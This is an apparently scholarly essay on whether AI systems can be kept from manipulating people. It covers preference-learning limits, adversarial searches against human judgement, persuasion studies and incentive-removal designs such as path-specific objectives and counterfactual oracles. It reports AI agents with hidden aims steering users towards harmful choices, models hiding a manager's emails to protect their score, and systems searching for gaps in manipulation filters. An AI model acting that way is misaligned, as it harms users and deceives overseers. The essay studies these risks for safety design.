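Another part of their result does not rely on that conjecture. Let $-R$ reverse all of a person's preferences, and let $-p$ be a planner that reverses whatever preferences it receives before applying $p$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The two reversals cancel out and add almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

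Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system may be manipulating people when it pushes them into situations where they choose very badly by their own preferences. If the gambler always does what they want most, they never choose badly, so no message to them could count as manipulation. If they always do what they want least, every choice they make is bad. An analyst with only behavioural data has no basis for choosing between these conclusions.

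One reply is that the conjecture may be false. If the brain produces behaviour through something like preferences and biases, the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain them, and the sensible explanation would then be as short as any other. The informal arguments also seem to rule out using simplicity to find laws of nature, since a physicist could replace the laws with a list of everything that ever happens, yet physicists still use simplicity to find them. This reply gives some reason to doubt the conjecture but doesn't address the reversed preferences.

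Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, rejects the conclusion that nobody can know what anyone wants. People judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. The theorem implies that they share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong hopes developers could supply a few of these assumptions as labelled examples, such as a case of the irrelevant-number effect marked as a bias. A system might then understand enough to learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction.

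Armstrong also describes a pessimistic possibility in which some biases resemble preferences too closely for a few examples to separate them. The irrelevant-number effect, for instance, looks formally much like a taste. Reading more psychology would not necessarily help a system, because it needs some grasp of preferences and biases before it can interpret what people write about themselves and learn from it.

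In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. A gambler who keeps betting might approve of a limit on their bets, which would suggest that the betting is a mistake. Such comparisons could reduce the number of assumptions needed. But a manipulative system can influence what people approve of as well as what they do. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also points out that no realistic model of how preferences lead to behaviour will be entirely free of error.

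### Average accuracy and rare messages

To rule out an incentive, an analyst has to know that no message available to the AI system affects the system's score by changing the person. A completeness score provides much weaker evidence, because it averages over the situations in a sample and rare ones barely count. Suppose errors range from 0 to 1, and the model with 88% completeness is as wrong as possible about a message that makes up one in a million of the sample. Correcting this mistake would raise the completeness score by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. But an AI system chooses its own messages and could send that one to every user, and then the model would be wrong every time.

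Optimisation can make the cases that a model misses common. Suppose a sales system can choose from a million messages, of which 1,000 raise sales by frightening the reader. The developers block the 990 that their model of human psychology recognises. If one of the other ten sells as well as the blocked messages did, a system that searches thoroughly will find and send it. Readers then get as many frightening messages as before, even though the model recognised 99% of the 1,000. Blocking the 990 would still help if the remaining ten sold less than a harmless message, or if the system's search were too limited to find them.

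The experiments on games show that researchers can automate the search for a model's failures. An algorithm designed 200 of the 486 games in the full data set so that a simple model of how people play would predict their moves badly. The more elaborate model in the table above predicts the same move as the simple model in all 486 games, so it would have the same weakness.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new stories, new rules and new subject areas, a harder test than using new participants. But they chose these tasks to see whether its predictions would carry over, and did not search for the tasks it would predict worst. Liu and Ding recommend testing such models on unusual cases. That would reveal more errors, but a search that finds no more may only have stopped too soon, and a system used by millions of people can keep searching for much longer.

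## Do unforeseen ways of influencing people keep turning up, and how strong are they?

Researchers have run a few searches of this kind on people. In some, they used a computer to look for anything that would change people's responses, without starting from a list of known tactics. The results give some idea of what an analyst's list might leave out.

### Images altered to fool machines

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". Someone who knows how the network works can calculate small changes to the pixels of a cat picture that make the network label it "truck" with high confidence. People still see a cat, so most researchers assumed that these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, affected only machines.

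Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs to fool ten image-recognition networks at once, then showed them to 38 people for about a sixteenth of a second each. In one condition, neither answer on offer was right, so someone might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. People chose the targeted animal more often than chance would predict. When the right answer was available, the alterations caused more mistakes than the same alterations turned upside down, so poorer picture quality alone could not explain the effect. With unlimited time, people generally saw what was really there.

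Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit, so participants could compare two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked. When asked, for instance, which of two copies of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat, they tended to pick the one the researchers had altered towards "cat", even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

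With changes that small, people made the targeted choice 52% of the time in one experiment, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that wasn't used to design the images made it 85.3% of the time. A million people facing such a choice would split 520,000 to 480,000, and hardly any of them could say why.

An earlier critique, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with networks fell to near chance under tighter controls, and suggested that participants had been making educated guesses from features such as colour. It examined older experiments, many of which used conspicuous patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues answered part of this criticism by asking two questions about the same pair of pictures, such as which looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. People's choices changed with the question, so they were not simply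 picking the clearer picture.

Nobody used a model of human psychology to design these images. The search ran on machines, and its results carried over to people because people and machines respond to some of the same patterns. Both teams worry that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make them look more trustworthy. Neither team tested this, so the experiments show that the images can affect what people see, but not that they can affect whom people trust.

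### An adversary trained on human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a model of people to search for ways to influence their choices. They trained one neural network to imitate recorded human choices, then trained a second, the adversary, by rewarding it for steering the first towards a chosen response. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

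In one task, people chose repeatedly between two options, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary decided which options would carry a reward on each turn, but it had to assign each option the same number of rewards over the whole task. People still picked the option it favoured about 70% of the time. The adversary achieved this largely by placing the other option's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that option, so most of those rewards went unclaimed.

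The adversary also succeeded in the other two tasks. In one, it ordered a series of signals so that people more often pressed a button when they should have held back. In the other, it played an investment game with them. These tasks allowed few responses and the adversary controlled almost everything in them, which made people easier to steer than they would be in a conversation. But it never lied, argued or appealed to anyone's feelings, so someone checking its behaviour against a list of persuasive tactics would probably have found nothing.

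### A route that bypasses beliefs

On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television showed red and blue light flashing about 12 times a second for a few seconds. Ambulances took 685 viewers, most of them children, to hospital, many with seizures or similar symptoms. The flashes acted on the visual system regardless of what a child believed or wanted. A human model with only beliefs, desires and emotions would have no node for this route.

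Neurologists already knew that flickering light could cause seizures, and Britain had introduced rules for broadcasters after an advertisement caused seizures in 1993. The programme's makers evidently didn't see the danger in their own episode. An analyst can also miss a way of influencing people that specialists in another field have known about for decades.

### Agents with only a hidden aim

Language models can also manipulate people without instructions on how to do it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary decisions with an AI agent, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone close. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

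One agent tried to help the user. A second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a set of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. These are the shares of cases in which people switched to a harmful option:

| Agent | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim only | 61.4% | 42.3% |
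| Hidden aim and taught strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The study's summary gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the helpful agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim, but the pattern is the same. Teaching the agent strategies made no detectable difference to how often people switched, though with fewer than 40 people per group on average, the study could have missed a moderate one. In the purchasing scenarios, the strategies seemed to affect how people rated the options. They may also have made the agent's ulterior motive easier to notice, since 28.9% of its users in those scenarios mentioned signs of one, compared with 13.2% for the untaught agent.

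This result shows that developers cannot prevent manipulation by leaving tactics out of an agent's instructions. It doesn't show that the untaught agent invented anything. The language model was trained on a great deal of text about selling and persuading, so it probably used tactics that someone had already described.

Other studies cannot find unlisted tactics because they test only tactics that researchers chose in advance. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave more than 200 people AI answers with explanations, some of which defended wrong answers. People trusted the wrong answers almost as much as the right ones, especially when the explanation sounded like an expert's, with citations and a neutral tone. But each explanation combined a type of reasoning, a type of evidence, a style and a format from a fixed menu of 126 possible combinations, so the experiment could not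 test any explanation outside that menu.

### The problem of unconceived alternatives

These cases suggest an argument by induction. People have long listed ways to influence one another, and others have kept finding ways the lists left out. Today's lists are therefore probably incomplete too, even if nobody can say what is missing.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a general argument of this kind about science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of. This reasoning fails if the true theory is one they haven't thought of, a danger Stanford calls the problem of unconceived alternatives.

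One of Stanford's main examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin thought that each part of a parent's body shed particles, which then formed the same part in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never conceived of the alternative that parent and child resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. The evidence at the time also supported this alternative well, and later biologists accepted it. Since capable scientists have repeatedly missed such alternatives, Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

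An analyst who rules out manipulation after checking every known tactic relies on the same kind of elimination. The analyst is arguably in a worse position, because an AI system trained to raise its score may search for gaps in a model of human psychology, while nothing in nature was searching for gaps in Darwin's theory.

The argument concerns what people manage to think of, so it bears only on completeness in practice. It also matters only if the analyst splits the node $H$ into features, because a single $H$ already covers unforeseen routes such as seizures and pixel patterns.

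### Are the discoveries thinning out?

One reply to Stanford is that science has changed. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach points out that scientists have done most of their work in recent decades, and that their best theories have survived it. Research on persuasion has also grown, so perhaps few gaps remain.

The experiments above partly support this reply. Each found a new way to use a known kind of influence. Everyone knew that changing a picture can change what people see in it, and by the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner had shown that the timing of rewards shapes what animals do. A list with broad headings such as "perception" and "reward" would have covered both experiments, and entirely new headings seem to be rare.

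But broad headings cause the same false alarms as $H$, since a node for perception flags both an ordinary holiday photograph and an altered one. An analyst needs finer categories to tell the two apart, and the experiments kept finding new cases at that finer level.

Sabour and colleagues sorted the taught agent's messages by strategy, which gives a rough idea of how much a detailed list of tactics misses. Among messages about purchases, 1.4% fit none of the listed strategies, as did 2.9% of those about emotional problems. Most of these reassured users and reinforced what they already thought. The list covered nearly all the messages, but this was a favourable test because the agent's instructions included the strategies.

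Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a list is still missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it from their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose someone has sorted $N$ examples into types, and $n_1$ of those types have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next example belongs to a new type is then roughly

$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}.$$

If an analyst sorts 1,000 manipulative messages by tactic and finds 6 tactics that appear only once, the next message has about a 0.6% chance of using a tactic not yet on the list. As the analyst finds new tactics less often, this chance falls towards zero.

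The estimate assumes that the next message comes from the same source as the first 1,000. This assumption fails once developers block the listed tactics, as in the sales example. New technology also changes the source, because a chatbot that remembers a user for years can use tactics that a television advertisement can't. A low rate of discovery is therefore reassuring about systems like those sampled, but much less so about a system that gains by getting around the list.

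Researchers are more likely to publish a search that finds a new kind of influence than one that finds nothing, so the published record may make such discoveries look easier than they are. Measuring this bias would require counting the failed searches. Past discoveries still give good reason to expect more gaps in any finite model of human psychology, but they don't show how many there are or how much influence a system would gain from them.

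### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on the size of AI influence concerns ordinary persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

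| Persuader | Average shift in points, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. The 43 who came back after about eight hours of coaching on how the AI argued still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write at a debater's length and speed. Its messages then averaged 55 words instead of 294, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

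Across different kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first two explanations are compatible with people weighing what they read, while the third looks more like bypassing their judgement. An analyst would draw different diagrams for these explanations, even though the measured effect is the same.

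The AI also persuaded participants to donate more of their own money. They could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. In earlier studies with shorter follow-ups, more of the effect remained. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States.

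This research shows that AI can be very effective at a kind of persuasion people already understand. It can't show how effective an unforeseen method would be, because the researchers told every model which strategy to use. To change opinions, they told the models to provide information, which earlier work had found most effective. A model free to search for a better strategy could exceed 13 points.

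### Eight weeks of covert argument

Conversations in a study differ from ordinary use because participants have agreed to have them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, it covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

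Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a yes-or-no question about the policy by 1 percentage point, whereas the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer measure of attitudes, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to talk about politics.

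The result doesn't show that hiding the intent makes an argument weaker, because the open conversation was about the policy from the start, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise. Other experiments have tested disclosure directly, with mixed results. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken the AI's effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of 60 British policy issues. People may react differently to a warning in a dispute over policy than in one over facts.

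Real-world evidence also suggests modest effects so far. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to the real world. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns spent more than $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 American elections, apparently without much effect. Many of the advertisements were too absurd to believe, and some foreign campaigns mostly reached their own accounts. Because these problems were specific to the advertisements and their distribution, they are weak evidence of how much a chatbot that people already consult every day could influence them.

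The eight-week experiment is better evidence about such a chatbot, but only for the method it tested. The researchers chose covert argument in advance and measured its effect on one policy view. A system scored on changing that view could try other methods, such as bringing the subject up more often or making the user more dependent on its advice, and keep whichever worked. It could also change something the researchers did not measure, such as whom the user trusts.

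A small average effect can also include severe harm to a few people. Most children who watched the *Pokémon* episode were unaffected, so its average effect on the audience was tiny. Suppose an unforeseen kind of message seriously harms one user in 10,000. An experiment that sent it to all 3,160 participants would have about a 27% chance of including anyone it would harm. If a chatbot sent it to 100 million users, it would harm about 10,000 of them.

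## If the model of the mind were complete, would removing the incentive be enough?

Suppose the diagram showed every way a message can affect a person, and every arrow was right. The developers could then find each incentive to influence someone's mind and redesign the objective to remove the harmful ones. But a system with no incentive to change a person's beliefs might still change them, which would leave the person just as badly off.

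### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a general method for removing such incentives. They first separate the parts of the world whose value designers can specify, such as the bandwidth a video service uses, from what they call delicate state. A feature is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are delicate because nobody can specify which beliefs a recommender should be rewarded for producing, and a system that tried to change them could do a lot of damage.

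Designers can be unable to specify a reward for several reasons. The possible values may have no ethical ranking, or they may have one that nobody trusts the designers to describe. Sometimes the law forbids the reward, as when a trading system would earn money by moving a market price.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore have the system ignore part of its own effect. A path-specific objective scores each action by the utility it would bring if the delicate state were whatever some default action would have made it. Write $Z$ for the delicate state, $a$ for the action and $\bar a$ for the default. The score is

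$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right],$$

the expected utility when the system does $a$ but $Z$ takes the value it would have had under $\bar a$. Nothing the system does can change $Z_{\bar a}$, so no path runs from the decision through the delicate state to the score, and the path criterion rules the incentive out. The recommender that earns its score from predicted clicks is a special case, as is the matchmaking system that scores purchases at the player's original ranking.

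### A person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route runs beside a river, but a person is standing on it.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, task ends | Reward 1, task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, task ends |
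| Push the person | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, earning 10. Under the path-specific objective, the score is calculated as if the person were still standing on the path, so the system gains nothing by pushing them. It takes the long way and earns 1. A penalty of 11 for pushing would work equally well here, because pushing would then earn a total of −1. But designers can write that penalty only because they know exactly what they want for the person, and they don't know that for a delicate state.

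The system still responds to its circumstances, so if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version that acts at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushes the person by accident and then walks past to collect the 10. Its average reward rises from 1 to 1.43, but falls to 0.9 once the penalty of 11 is counted. A recommender of this kind would not try to make a user angry, but if it did so by accident, it would then choose posts to suit an angry user.

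Holtman gives an example closer to real recommenders in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), the post that introduced the matchmaking game. A system lines up five posts, and the user reaches each one by clicking a link. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on a post about cats. The chance for a first post about pandas is only 40%, but anyone who clicks on it becomes so keen on pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore bring 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts just under 1. If the system scores the posts as if the user's interest in pandas stayed at its original level, the panda posts are worth only about 0.66 clicks, so the system shows cats and the user's interests don't change.

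With a detailed enough diagram, designers can exclude one route to a feature and keep another. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a person who watches an AI system and can override it. The system can avoid an override by behaving well and letting the person see that, or by tampering with what the person sees. Both routes pass through the person's observations, so the path criterion flags both. *The Veto Variable* separates them by cutting the route that runs through the system's actual conduct. If the system still gains by changing what the person observes, it has an incentive to deceive the person. Similarly, the designers of the language tutor could let it earn trust through accuracy but not through flattery.

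### The same choice without the incentive

In the small recommender from the start, a calm user gives 2 clicks to apolitical posts and 3 to political ones, and a stirred-up user gives 5 and 6. If apolitical posts are the default, posts are scored by the clicks a calm user would give them, so political posts score 3 and apolitical posts 2. The system still shows political posts, and the user ends up just as stirred up as before. The diagram has no missing nodes or arrows, and the repair removes the incentive over the user's mood, but it doesn't help the user.

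The repair changes the system's choice only when political posts get more clicks than apolitical posts from a stirred-up user but not from a calm one. If a calm user gave political posts 1 click instead of 3, an ordinary system would still show them because a stirred-up user gives them 6. The repaired system would compare that 1 click with the 2 for apolitical posts and show apolitical posts instead.

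Farquhar and colleagues had mixed results when they tested the method in a simulated recommender. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and each system earns a point per click. Users who click on what they see come back more often, and all users become slightly more interested in the topics the system shows them. Every so often, copies of the best-scoring systems replace the worst. Without intervention, this process favours systems that draw in predictable users and make their tastes more predictable.

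Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but left the systems free to build loyalty, since there is nothing wrong with earning it through good service. They tried three defaults for the preferences:

- the user's starting preferences
- the preferences that random recommendations would have produced
- a rule by which each user's favourite topic gains a little at every step

Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Preferences drifted somewhat even when a system picked articles at random.

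The remaining drift occurs because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender keeps showing them the topic they already like, so its recommendations move preferences faster than random ones. An older method, which keeps moving the systems between groups of users, slowed the drift at first, but it also made the systems more accurate, and preferences eventually drifted further. Farquhar and colleagues assumed that users grow fonder of what they see, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how fast real tastes change. It does show that a recommender can change its users' preferences just by making accurate recommendations.

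### Stability

Removing an incentive therefore protects people only if the influence that remains is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a feature stable if influence not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. They compare a feature that is delicate but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but not if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

Similarly, a website may require users to type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their work. Nobody types that by accident, but the requirement wouldn't stop an intruder. Path-specific objectives suit features with this kind of protection, because they remove the incentive to manipulate the feature and rely on the feature to withstand accidental influence.

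One example proves that a feature is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues think that stability is hard to prove. If deliberate influence can harm a feature, some sequence of actions harms it, and a system could take the same actions for another reason. So no delicate feature is stable under every possible behaviour. Designers can only gather evidence about how likely a particular system is to take the harmful actions.

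Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others pull them in many directions. The eight-week chatbot experiment offers some support, since even deliberate covert argument barely moved people's views on a policy. But a repaired recommender searches a huge collection of posts for the ones that bring the most clicks, rather than choosing at random. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the content that most interests a user, given what they already believe, may also be the content that would radicalise them. The system would then pick radicalising posts as reliably as if it were trying to radicalise people.

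*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) warns that the absence of an incentive over one feature means little in practice if another feature acts as a proxy for it. Proxies are probably common in a human mind. Posts that hold someone's interest in local crime also tend to make them afraid of it. If designers remove the incentive to influence fear but not the one to influence interest, the system may choose the same posts as one trying to frighten people. A complete diagram would show both features and every link between them, but the designers would still have to decide whether to remove the incentive to influence interest as well.

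### A score that no experiment can supply

Even where the method would help, designers may not be able to calculate the score. It depends on what a user would click after seeing one post while holding the opinions that a different post would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally cannot measure those clicks once effects last more than one step.

The difficulty arises when something lies on both an allowed route and an excluded one. Suppose today's post affects whether a user comes back tomorrow. Coming back leads directly to more clicks, which the designers are willing to count. It also exposes the user to posts that change their opinions, and the designers want to exclude any clicks that result from those changes. The score must therefore combine whether the user actually returns after the new post with the opinions they would have had after the default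 post.

Say that half of all users return after either post. Returning changes a user's opinions, and a returning user with changed opinions gives 10 clicks. A separate experiment shows that a returning user whose opinions had not changed would give 4. Users who stay away give none. (The numbers are only an illustration.) The score for the new post then depends on who returns:

| Who returns | Opinions under the default, for those the new post brings back | Score of the new post |
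|---|---|---|
| The same half after either post | Changed | 5 |
| Opposite halves | Unchanged | 2 |

A randomised trial looks the same in both cases, however large it is, because half of each group comes back. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to know what each user would have done after seeing the other post, but each user sees only one of the two that day.

In a simulation, operators can find the answer by rerunning the same user with a different post. Outside a simulation, Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating how the delicate state would have developed, or holding it at its present value. Such estimates may be inaccurate, but they still remove the incentive as long as the system cannot affect them. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, points to another approach, which infers a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour over long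 sequences of interactions. This approach depends on assumptions about how opinions change, which clicks alone cannot confirm.

### Which default, and for whom?

Farquhar and colleagues list several other difficulties. Someone has to choose the variables, and in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into them. With the complete model imagined here, that choice would already be made, but designers would still need to at least partly observe people's beliefs to estimate how those beliefs would have developed. They would also have to decide which features are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

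Choosing the default involves a value judgement too. If the default is what would have happened without the recommender, designers must decide what "without" means. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the user might have seen posts in order of date, used a competitor's service or stayed off such platforms altogether. People might also have become more polarised without the system, and a default based on that would treat their polarisation as natural.

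Optimising for people's present preferences avoids some of these choices but can entrench harmful preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, values at the outset and then optimises for that. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

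In their other example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would want to see more of them if he came to believe them. Suppose each post's score depends on Bob's opinions at the time. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first conspiracy post but gains 100 for each later one, so over a long enough period it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring every post by Bob's initial opinions prevents this if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he already believes the theories, the system keeps showing them to him. The system has no instrumental control incentive over his later opinions, because they don't affect the score, but it still keeps them fixed.

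Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing. Knowing exactly how Bob's opinions change would not settle which version of Bob the system should serve.

### Impact incentives

If side effects are the problem, an analyst could look for them directly. A 2025 revision of the paper by Carey and colleagues adds a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers features that a system will predictably affect whether or not it gains by doing so. Carey defines it by comparing the system with a baseline policy $\pi'$, such as showing only harmless posts. Let $X^\pi$ be the value of a feature under policy $\pi$, and let $\delta$ measure the distance between two values. An impact incentive over $X$ exists if, for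 some threshold $c$ above zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(X^{\pi}, X^{\pi'}\right)\right] > c \quad \text{for every optimal policy } \pi.$$

This means that every optimal policy moves the feature more than $c$ away from its value under the baseline. The repaired recommender meets this definition because its only optimal policy is to show political posts, which stir the user up, whereas a baseline of apolitical posts would keep the user calm.

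Carey proves that a diagram allows an impact incentive over a feature exactly when both the feature and the utility are downstream of the decision. The feature doesn't have to lie on a path from the decision to the utility. If the decision can't affect the feature, every policy leaves it the same. If the decision can't affect the utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has zero impact because impact is measured from it.

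The impact criterion also avoids a weakness of the path criterion that Carey credits Paul Christiano with pointing out. A Q-learner stores an estimate of the reward that follows each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest estimate. If an analyst treats the reward as the utility, a path can run from the system's posts through the user's later mood to the reward. If the analyst treats the stored estimate as the utility, that path disappears, because the estimate depends only on the present situation and the action. The system is the same in both diagrams, and its influence on the user can be just as finely tuned to the reward. The path criterion therefore gives different results for the two diagrams, whereas the impact criterion flags the user's mood in both.

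The drawback is that the criterion raises many more alarms. A system's score almost always depends on its decisions, so the criterion flags every mental feature that the system's output can affect. It even flags the beliefs of people who read the output of the theorem-proving system with the tamper-proof checker. That alarm is reasonable, since a proof can mislead its readers, but the designers learn from it only that people will read the proofs. To learn which side effects are large enough to matter, they need the full definition, with numbers for how much each policy changes each feature.

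The definition can also miss harm, because it requires every optimal policy to have the impact. Ward and colleagues described a recommender that can keep a user watching equally well with content the user prefers or with addictive content. If the baseline is the preferred content, one optimal policy matches it exactly, so there is no impact incentive. The system may still choose the addictive content.

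To limit side effects, designers can penalise the system for moving a feature away from its baseline. Carey recommends this when designers know what value the feature should have. For example, if political campaigners are filling a platform with extreme content, a path-specific objective would let users drift towards extremism, whereas a penalty would give the recommender an incentive to suppress the content. But like other impact measures, this penalty also gives the recommender an incentive to control users' opinions.

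A penalty can be easier to measure than a path-specific score. Designers can show the two kinds of feed to randomly chosen groups and compare the spread of opinions in each, without estimating what any one user would have thought in the other group. But the comparison can miss changes that cancel out. If a feed moves 50 people from left to right and 50 others from right to left, the spread of opinions stays the same.

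### Manipulation learned from text

All these methods change what a system gains from influencing people, so they don't address the manipulation that language models learn by imitating their training text. Carroll and colleagues note that this manipulation can be so subtle that developers would find it difficult to filter out.

Training with a path-specific objective afterwards would not necessarily remove what the model had learned. Suppose the language tutor flatters pupils in a tenth of its replies because people in its training text did so, and that flattery affects test results only through the pupil's trust. The objective excludes effects that pass through trust, so it gives the same score to a flattering reply and a plain one that teach equally well. It therefore creates no incentive to flatter more often or to stop.

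Experiments with language models show how much can depend on the model and its instructions. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models on 13,590 scenarios, varying the reward for success, how useful manipulation was for achieving it, and whether the instructions forbade or allowed manipulation. In the first five kinds of task, the reward had the largest effect only in a bargaining game, where some versions fined the models for misstating how much they valued the goods. The instructions mattered most in a game about contributing to a common fund, and the usefulness of manipulation mattered most in a debate, a sales conversation and a hiring committee.

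These results don't show that incentives are unimportant. A seller has an incentive to lie, in the sense used here, when a product is defective and an honest answer would lose the sale, but Zaman and colleagues count this as task difficulty. They also varied the rewards that models faced during a task, not the rewards used to train them.

Their sixth task gives clearer evidence that the incentive alone does not determine behaviour. Each model sorted a manager's email under hidden instructions which said that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. Even when the instructions permitted manipulation, Anthropic's Claude almost never hid these messages. Four of the other five models mishandled them more than 25 percentage points more often than other messages. All six faced the same task with the same reward, so a diagram of the task would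 be identical for each, and an analyst could not tell from it which models would hide the messages from the manager.

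## Can limiting what the system can say or know replace a model of the mind?

A developer who cannot identify every way to manipulate a person can instead restrict what the system tells people. One way is to build an oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. An oracle can still manipulate the people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a worst case, that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it would gain most by getting people to release it, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade them to. They propose two designs meant to be safe and useful even under these assumptions.

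### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Usually it answers and shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally, at random, an erasure happens instead. The answer then stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic scorer waits to see how close it came to the truth. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

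where $F$ is the quantity people asked about, $o$ is the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure $E$ happens and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, which means that the answer with the highest average score is the expected value of $F$. One such rule is minus the squared error, $-(F-o)^2$.

An erased answer cannot affect $F$, because nobody has read it. The oracle therefore does best by answering $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the value it expects if its answer stays hidden, and persuading a reader does not increase its reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws this as two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, and the reward depends only on the other. No path then runs through a reader to the reward, so even a diagram with the single node $H$ shows no incentive to manipulate readers, provided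 that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scorer.

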